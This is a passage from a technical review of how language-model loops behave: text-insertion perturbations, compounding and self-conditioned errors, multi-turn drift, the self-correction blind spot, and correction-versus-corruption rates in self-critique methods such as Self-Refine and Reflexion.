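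Later Claude models end up in other states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of conversations, and models from version 4.5 onwards never reached it. Exchanges dwindled to single emoji in 66% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but in about 55% of conversations the two copies ended up repeatedly discussing their inability to finish. These end states differ between model versions, so a developer who upgrades the model has to check for them again.

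### How much text moves a settled loop

Unlike these studies, Kaplanski measured how hard it is to push a loop out of the state it has settled into. The tests used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the main experiment, the model continued a short text for 30 steps under the append rule at a temperature of 0.8, and the scaffold kept only the latest 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens. Each disturbed run had an undisturbed twin with the same starting text and settings. Kaplanski inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens into the disturbed run at a fixed step. The passage came from late in a different run of the same loop, so it read like a plausible continuation. A separate model embedded the last 4,000 characters of the context, and a program sorted the embeddings into clusters.

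Two undisturbed twins ended in different clusters about 35% of the time through random sampling alone. This rate is the stochastic floor. With about 40 inserted tokens, or roughly two sentences, half the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. The figure levelled off at about 67%, which is 32 percentage points above the floor. Without the undisturbed pairs, someone could mistake the whole 67% for the effect of the insertion.

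If the insertion redirects a share q of the runs and the rest diverge from their twins at the usual rate of 35%, then q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.67, so q is about 0.49. This share is larger than the 32-point increase in divergence because some of the redirected runs would have diverged anyway.

The floor also has to be measured in the same kind of loop as the experiment. When Kaplanski inserted off-topic paragraphs into the continuation loop, only 22–26% of runs switched clusters, which was no more than noise. In a loop of role-played dialogue, 62% of runs switched after only five off-topic tokens, and larger amounts raised the rate only slightly. Five tokens seem unlikely to redirect most conversations, so much of that 62% may be ordinary divergence between dialogues.

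### Memory length and lasting change

Inserted text can make a run jump to another cluster, but the run may later drift back. Kaplanski therefore counted lasting departures, in which a run left its starting cluster at the insertion and was still outside it at the final step. Under a stricter measure, the run also had to finish in the cluster it had jumped to. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a scaffold that kept the full history for all 30 steps.

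| Memory | Inserted tokens | Still outside the starting cluster at the end | Still in the cluster it jumped to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 12,000 characters | 400 | about 36% | about 16% |
| Full history | 400 | about 50% | below 50% |
| Full history | 1,500 | 75–80% | 51% |
| Full history | 2,000 | 75–80% | 32% |
| Full history | 3,000 | 75–80% | 41% |

With clipped memory, the inserted passage usually dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, while with the full history it stayed there to the end. In a fair comparison, using 400-token insertions, lasting departures rose from about 36% with clipped memory to about 50% with the full history. The higher figure of 75–80% also reflects larger insertions, which Kaplanski did not try with clipped memory.

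Clipping old text protects a loop from stray passages, but it also makes the loop harder to correct. If a user tells a coding agent at step 10 not to change the date format, and the scaffold later cuts that message, the correction is lost. Whether clipping makes a loop safer therefore depends on whether the removed text was harmful or useful.

Most of the fall from 51% to 32% in the last column comes from the measurement, not from very large insertions being less effective. At about four characters a token, a 1,500-token passage fills the 4,000-character window that the embedding model reads. The cluster just after the insertion therefore reflects the inserted passage, while the cluster at the end reflects what the model wrote afterwards. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the three figures became 53%, 46% and 46%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The content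 of the passage also mattered. Repeating one passage to fill the space produced lasting departures in 54–58% of runs, compared with 74–79% for a mixture of different passages.

These percentages also depend on which text the researcher embeds. With clipped memory and 400 tokens, the stricter measure gives about 16% when applied to the recent context, but 27% when applied only to the model's final reply. Kaplanski worked alone and repeated the experiments on only one other model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano. The memory effect probably has the same direction in other systems, since a model cannot respond to text that has dropped out of its context. The thresholds, such as 40 or 400 tokens, may not carry over to larger models or to agents that use tools.

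### When the inserted text becomes the state

Under the replace rule, nearly every insertion seemed to send the loop to a different cluster, even at the smallest sizes. This makes replace loops look extremely fragile, but the cause is mostly in how Kaplanski inserted the text. In the default procedure, the inserted passage took the place of the model's output. In an append loop it joins the earlier text, but in a replace loop it becomes the entire state:

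state(t+1) = inserted text

The old text is gone before the model reads the new one. The experimenter has in effect stopped one loop and started another from a different text, so it would be surprising if the two ended in the same place.

To separate the two effects, Kaplanski showed the passage to the model for one step but saved the model's own output as the next state. Switching then fell by 60 to 80 percentage points in the replace loops, to 12–32%, but by only 14 to 34 points in the append loop. The append loop now switched at least as often as the replace loops, so the model was no easier to redirect under the replace rule.

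Suppose the coding agent's scaffold keeps only the latest patch, and a faulty tool overwrites the file with a patch for another project. The next round then starts from the wrong patch, however good the model is. The scaffold needs a fix, such as a check before anything overwrites the state. Replace loops are vulnerable to this failure because they keep no older text from which the model could recover. If the wrong patch only appears in a message beside the right one, the model can ignore it.

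### Stable text can be wrong

A loop's stability describes how its text changes, so a false statement can be as stable as a true one. Kaplanski notes that if a model keeps repeating an invented fact, the measurements show a settled loop. Similarity scores can also hide a change of meaning. In Tacheny's rewriting loop, the model was told to preserve the meaning exactly, and consecutive versions always scored as similar. By round 50, however, the text described music as connecting people "across cultures and time zones", and the opening sentence's mention of generations was gone.

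Wu and colleagues tried to check quality separately by asking Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-0 runs. It preferred the tenth version every time and gave all versions full marks for technical fidelity. Its average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 for the originals to 4.1 after the first round and 5.0 by the tenth. More than half of the gain came after the first round, although the abstracts had nearly stopped changing by then. Small edits may have made a large difference, or the judge may favour heavily polished prose. The test used only ten abstracts and one model as judge, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

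The researchers suggest stopping such a loop once the edits stay small for several rounds. This saves money, because further rounds mostly make minor wording changes, but the stopping rule does not catch factual errors. GPT-5.5 had instructions to preserve every claim and number, so if an original abstract gave an accuracy of 94% where the experiment had found 49%, the abstract would still give 94% after ten rounds of perfectly following those instructions.

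## How do a model's earlier mistakes affect its later steps?

When a model repeatedly polishes its output, a wrong number can persist from round to round without making anything else worse. In a task with many dependent steps, such as repairing a program, one mistake may also make later ones more likely. Or the system may detect the mistake and correct it.

### The compounding calculation

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. At 99% reliability per step, it gets 100 steps in a row right 36.6% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90.5% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it in 2023 to claim that models writing one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

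Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so raising per-step reliability by 0.9 percentage points lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

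Both conclusions assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the system never recovers from one. Under those assumptions, a 1% error rate leaves 36.6% of 100-step runs free of errors. If the rate instead climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over the run, about 13% of runs are free of errors. If it stays at 1% but the system repairs four out of five errors before they do any harm, about 82% of runs succeed.

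Errors that cause further errors have a less obvious effect. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes them with a simple formula, in which the failure rate at step t is

q · (1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the failure rate when everything before was correct and c is the amount that each earlier error adds. With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the failure rate reaches 7.1% by step 100, and an average run contains 3.1 errors instead of 1. But 36.6% of runs are still free of errors, because the extra errors occur only in runs that already have one. This kind of dependence therefore matters most for systems that could otherwise survive a mistake. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

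### Putting errors into a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested for this dependence with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers began with seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had them answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

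To test whether the mistakes themselves caused more mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, scoring only the latest addition so that an old error did not automatically count as a new one. If the history gave the previous total as 41 when it should have been 40, and the next number was 7, an answer of 48 counted as correct.

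Because of the longer context, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a history full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

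Larger models stayed accurate over more turns than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to that history.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, which is trained by reinforcement learning and has them write out their working before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to work step by step did not remove the effect. The thinking models' working did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring old answers is easier in this task than in most, because the dictionary and all the words are still in the prompt. A coding agent that has overwritten a file,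 by contrast, has to work with the changed file.

Two other remedies were less general. When the researchers told models to check the previous total before continuing, the Gemma3 models improved at first but collapsed sooner, because the checks filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt worked better, but this suits tasks where the model needs nothing older than the last total. Like the clipped memory in Kaplanski's experiments, it would also discard any old text that was still useful.

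### Errors in real agent runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and science tasks. The agents used several recent model families, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Human annotators labeled every step in the software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

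This ratio does not show how much of the effect the earlier error caused, since an agent may make several mistakes in a row simply because that part of the task is hard. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined factual claims in long answers and found that, at the largest model size, an unsupported claim was 2.85 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio fell to 1.71 when the researchers counted only answers containing both kinds of claim, where the model evidently knew something about the topic. At the smallest size, it fell from 1.28 to 1.08. With this control, the effect was much smaller but still grew with model size.

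How much such a ratio matters in practice also depends on how common errors are after correct steps. Suppose a step is 12 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step. If 1% of steps go wrong after a correct step, the overall error rate settles at only about 1.1%. If 5% do, it settles at about 11%, because 60% of steps that follow an error also go wrong.

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, which contradicts the assumption that they never recover. In 38.5% of runs, however, they never detected the mistake. Agents on the software tasks were often unaware of their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed what they had missed, for example through error messages. Agents on the terminal tasks were more likely to notice an error, but they got less of this feedback and tended to stay stuck. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery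 depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold, but they compared only existing scaffolds, so a better one might still help.

### Getting lost in a conversation

In the adding task, the model had everything it needed at each turn. But users often leave out details at first, so a model that answers too early has to guess, and its guess becomes part of the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens next by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. For example, one school arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the melting is a separate piece. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

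In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models worked on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Their average scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Giving them all the pieces together in a list lowered scores by only about 5%, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the drop.

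Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model. The score at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but whether they did so in a given conversation depended much more on chance.

Another test, with two models on four of the tasks, helps separate the effect of the earlier conversation from that of missing information.

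| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces, all in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces, over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces over several turns, then all repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contained the same information as the single message in the second row, but scores were 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o. The main difference is that the model also had the earlier conversation in its context, including its own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on these answers, even when they were wrong. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead blames a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. The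 two explanations are compatible, since a model can misread a request and then build on its misreading.

The two reasoning models in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were about 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Thinking helped in the adding task, but it does not help with every kind of earlier mistake.

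### The blind spot for one's own errors

A model may be able to recognise a mistake and still build on it. Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote questions that often led ChatGPT and GPT-4 to give a wrong answer and then defend it with false claims. When asked about the mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%.

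Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, turned this into a controlled comparison. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." In one condition, the error is the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same words are in the user's message and the model writes a new reply. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

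A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both conditions, and 100% means it never recovers from the error in its own reply. The benchmark has 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had actually made. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

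Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models often had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the median number of words such as "Wait" or "However" per example was zero, compared with 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the arithmetic problems, the retrained model recovered from 55.6% of errors in the user's message and 36.3% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot fell from 97% to about 35%.

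Tsui inserted the errors, so the 64.5% figure does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as the user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch. Many of the others may have been too hard. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also suggests that difficulty was a factor for four smaller open models, which solved fewer than 40% of problems even when shown where the error was. These experiments start only from errors, so they can't measure the corruption rate, which is how often a model would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

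### The role label

Chat software labels each piece of text by its role, such as user message, model reply or tool output. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how much of the blind spot comes from this label. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated exactly the same claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory.

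The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, with the best label adding 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as stored memory.

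Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers ran controls with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic. It rejected the claim 16.7% of the time at first and 70% of the time with the memory label. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points. Putting the copy in a neutral wrapper with no role label raised it by 23.3 points, so the memory label accounted for the remaining 30 points of the increase. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to reject the claim.

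However, relabelling did not significantly change how often the final answer was right. Models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the false claim, which counted as a failure to correct it. The experiment therefore better explains why models do not point out errors than why they get answers wrong. A further test, on problems the model had originally solved, does suggest an effect on answers. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared only under an outside label. This protection is fragile, because adding one sentence telling the model to trust its memory raised the rate under an outside label to 70%.

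### Do reasoning models still have the blind spot?

Tsui found much smaller blind spots in reasoning models, and some were negative, meaning that the model did slightly better when the error was in its own text. When the error was in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89.4% with it on.

The results from Chen and colleagues are less uniform. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim every time under every label, though the test had only 57 trials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B rejected it 76.7% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and no other label improved that rate significantly. But Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, went from rejecting the claim 53.3% of the time in its own reasoning to 83.3% when the claim was labelled as stored memory. In these tests, reasoning training removes most of the blind spot, but not all of it in every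 model. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. Rahman and colleagues show that recent agents still miss many of their own mistakes, but they did not show the agents the same mistakes under another label, so the agents could have a blind spot or could simply be unable to recognize those mistakes.

### Accuracy on inputs the system has written

A test that gives a model only clean inputs cannot reveal these problems. DeepSeek-V3 was almost perfect at turn 100 of the adding task after a clean history, but it did worse after its own mistakes. Tests that use recorded expert sessions have the same weakness. To measure how a bad patch affects a coding agent's later steps, a tester can compare runs that start with a bad patch in the history to runs that start with a good one.

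The choice of patch matters because an inserted error may be much easier to spot than one the agent would make itself. The patch also needs the same role label as in real use. If the deployed scaffold leaves the patch in the model's own reply but the test presents it as a user's message, a model that tends to miss errors in its own replies will look better at finding its mistakes than it is.

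## Does a model improve its answer by criticising it?

A model that builds on its own mistakes might do better with a separate step for finding them. Self-critique can correct wrong answers but can also introduce errors into right ones, and early studies mostly reported only the net result.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its standard form. It uses one model, three prompts and no further training:

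1. The model writes a first draft.
2. The model reads the task and its latest draft and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt show it how to name a specific fault and a specific remedy. For a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one, the feedback might suggest the formula n(n+1)/2.
3. The model writes a new draft from the task, all earlier drafts and all earlier feedback.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or for at most four rounds.

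The researchers tried this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and the largest gains came on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. When judges compared its dialogue replies, they preferred the refined version 74.6% of the time and the first draft 25.4%. The researchers report this difference as a gain of 49.2 points. But both percentages come from the same comparison, so two equally good versions would have scored 50% each.

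Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback such as "improve the efficiency", and 27.5% with specific feedback.

The loop barely improved accuracy on school mathematics problems. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so it rarely had anything to revise. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, so the models could correct some of their wrong answers but could not identify which ones needed correcting.

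### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to repeated attempts at the same task. A language model makes an attempt, and an evaluator scores it. If the attempt fails, a model reads the record of it and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The scaffold adds this reflection to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping at most three reflections at a time.

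In one simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, failed to find the lamp again and ran out of attempts. It noted in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second trial it went there first and succeeded. The agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks over 12 trials, using a simple rule that detected repeated or excessive actions.

Whether Reflexion counts as self-critique depends on what evaluates its answers. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and gave the agent the result. A deployed system would not have this kind of feedback, known as oracle feedback. Given the relevant documents, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong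 one.

On programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests and the scaffold ran them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

An ablation on 50 hard Rust programming problems removed the tests and left only the reflection. GPT-4 then solved 52%, against 60% at the first attempt and 68% with both tests and reflection. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and introduced errors. The gap between 52% and 60% is only four problems, but later work found the same pattern on larger samples.

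### Removing the oracle

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier self-correction experiments in two versions. In the oracle version, the scaffold checked each answer against the correct one and stopped revising once they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

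| Model and test | First answer | With oracle feedback | Self-critique, one round | Self-critique, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The oracle can produce a gain even if the model's criticism is worthless. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that got a question wrong and then guessed at random among the four it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two further attempts. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the reported 89.7%.

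Part of the harm came from the prompt, which told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days, but its review began with a false claim that the answer was wrong. Neutral prompts reduced the harm but did not remove it. GPT-4-Turbo initially scored 91.5% on GSM8K, and after one round of self-criticism it scored between 88.0% and 91.0%, depending on which of three prompts was used.

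Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains came from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. In the original experiment, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any revision and 75.1% after it.

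### Corrections and corruptions

Two rates account for every one of these changes. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that a round turns right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Let p0 be the baseline accuracy, the share of tasks that the model solves before the round. Then a share 1 − p0 of the answers are wrong and the round corrects c of those, while a share p0 are right and the round corrupts γ of those. So

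change in accuracy = (1 − p0)·c − p0·γ

This is an identity that holds for any round, provided that the same tasks are scored in the same way before and after. Accuracy rises only if

c/γ > p0/(1 − p0)

The right-hand side is 1 at a baseline of 50%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair, so it needs a much higher ratio. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that at a baseline of 95%, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

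Reitich directly measured how often revision breaks a correct program. A small model, Llama 3.2, wrote programs for 960 Python tasks and then revised, without any feedback, only the 357 that had passed their tests. After revision, 28 of these failed, a corruption rate of 7.8%. If the model had also revised the 603 programs that failed at first, repairing 29 of them would have been enough to raise its overall accuracy. A model that started at 95% accuracy and had the same corruption rate would lose accuracy even if it repaired every failure.

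On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 191 correct answers out of 200 before the first round and 183 after it, so corruptions exceeded corrections by 8. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so there were between 0 and 9 corrections and between 8 and 17 corruptions. From these totals alone, the corruption rate must be between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the oracle version, the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. The scaffold never revised a correct answer in that version, so there were exactly four corrections.

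The missing counts are also needed to judge whether the drop could be due to chance. If corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 0 to 8 would occur in about 0.8% of experiments, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 17 in about 17%. Readers cannot tell which split occurred if a paper reports only accuracy before and after self-criticism.

### Many rounds

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, the accounting also predicts where a longer loop ends up. Let p(t) be the accuracy after t rounds. The next round keeps a share 1 − γ of the right answers and adds a share c of the wrong ones:

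p(t+1) = (1 − γ)·p(t) + c·(1 − p(t)) = c + (1 − c − γ)·p(t)

Accuracy stops changing when p(t+1) = p(t), which happens at

p* = c/(c + γ)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − γ. After t rounds,

p(t) = p* − (1 − c − γ)^t · (p* − p0)

Suppose c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05. Then p* is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, and each round leaves 65% of the remaining distance.

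| Rounds | Accuracy from a 60% start | Accuracy from a 95% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| Many | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The same critique step helps a model that starts below 85.7% accuracy and harms one that starts above it. This is the break-even condition rearranged, from c/γ > p0/(1 − p0) to p0 < c/(c + γ).

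Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they varied the starting accuracy, the loop still converged to the same final value. They call p* an upper bound, but it is a lower bound for a model that starts above it, such as one that starts at 95%.

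Their critique prompt asked the question again, and the model saw only its latest answer. The agreement therefore supports the formula for a loop in which each new answer replaces the last. Self-Refine appends every draft and all feedback, so two tasks with correct answers after round 3 may have very different histories and different chances of staying correct.

### When the rates change

Even under the replace rule, the average rates can change if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model always gets 20 out of 100 tasks wrong. On the other 80, it starts with 60 right, and each round it corrects 60% of its errors and corrupts 5% of its right answers. The first round corrects 12 of the 40 wrong answers, so c appears to be 0.30 and accuracy rises to 69%, as in the table. But accuracy levels off at about 74%, because a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the model cannot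 fix. Someone who measured one round and applied the formula would expect 85.7%.

A loop that stops when the model approves its own answer can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) grouped problems by the round in which the model accepted its answer. In the later groups, the model was poor at recognising right answers, so these stayed in the loop and risked being broken. Over successive rounds, revision broke more answers than it fixed. Some of this decline is to be expected, since the right answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop early.

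A short experiment can give only a rough estimate of how often a model corrects or corrupts its answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 191 right answers at first, 183 after one round of self-criticism and 178 after two. If the rates were constant, these totals would imply a correction rate of c ≈ 0.32 and a corruption rate of γ ≈ 0.057, or about 3 corrections and 11 corruptions in the first round. But one more right answer after the second round would raise the estimate of c to 0.44, and one fewer would lower it to 0.20.

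GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% and then rose to 41.8%. If the rates are constant, this pattern requires c + γ to be greater than 1, which means that a wrong answer was more likely to become right than a right answer was to stay right. A prompt that pushes the model to abandon its previous answer could have this effect.

### Which recent models gain?

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, April 2026) measured both rates for seven models on two mathematics datasets and one set of commonsense questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that did not lose accuracy all had corruption rates below 0.5%.

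Liu and Meng then changed the prompt to make GPT-4o-mini verify its answer before revising it. The corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds. The gain with the new prompt was small because the model still corrected very few errors.

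The 0.5% boundary is specific to these models and datasets. At a baseline accuracy of 90% and a correction rate of 5%, accuracy rises only if the corruption rate is below about 0.56%. At a baseline of 50% and the same correction rate, the limit would be 5%.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports much higher rates of both correction and corruption. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions that check its answer and then answers them. On three difficult datasets, the model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and corrupted 7.5% of its right ones. The paper concludes that self-correction works, but at these rates it improves accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 84%. The limit varies from about 80% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to 89% on HotPotQA.

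A model's correction rate also tends to depend on its initial accuracy. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make deeper errors because they already avoid the ones that are easy to fix. If so, self-critique becomes less useful as models improve, because they make fewer errors and those errors are harder to correct.

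### Tasks where answers are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which self-critique should work. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into each clause. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.

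They report corrections and corruptions as shares of all tasks. Dividing corrections by the number of answers that were wrong at first, and corruptions by the number that were right, gives the rates for two of their five models.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
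| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

SAT is the clearest case of successful self-critique in these studies. The models corrected most of their errors and hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, even when they started from a baseline above 75%.

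On HLE the two models also improved, though the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant. Both models abandoned most of their right answers, and accuracy rose only because they had so few to lose. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors. If either model had started at 50% accuracy and changed its right and wrong answers at the rates seen here, it would have lost more than 20 points.

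Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each BBEH subtask for how easily an answer can be verified and how much reasoning it requires. Self-critique improved answers more on subtasks with higher ratings; the rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. It brought little or no gain on subtasks such as recommending a film, where there is not much to check.

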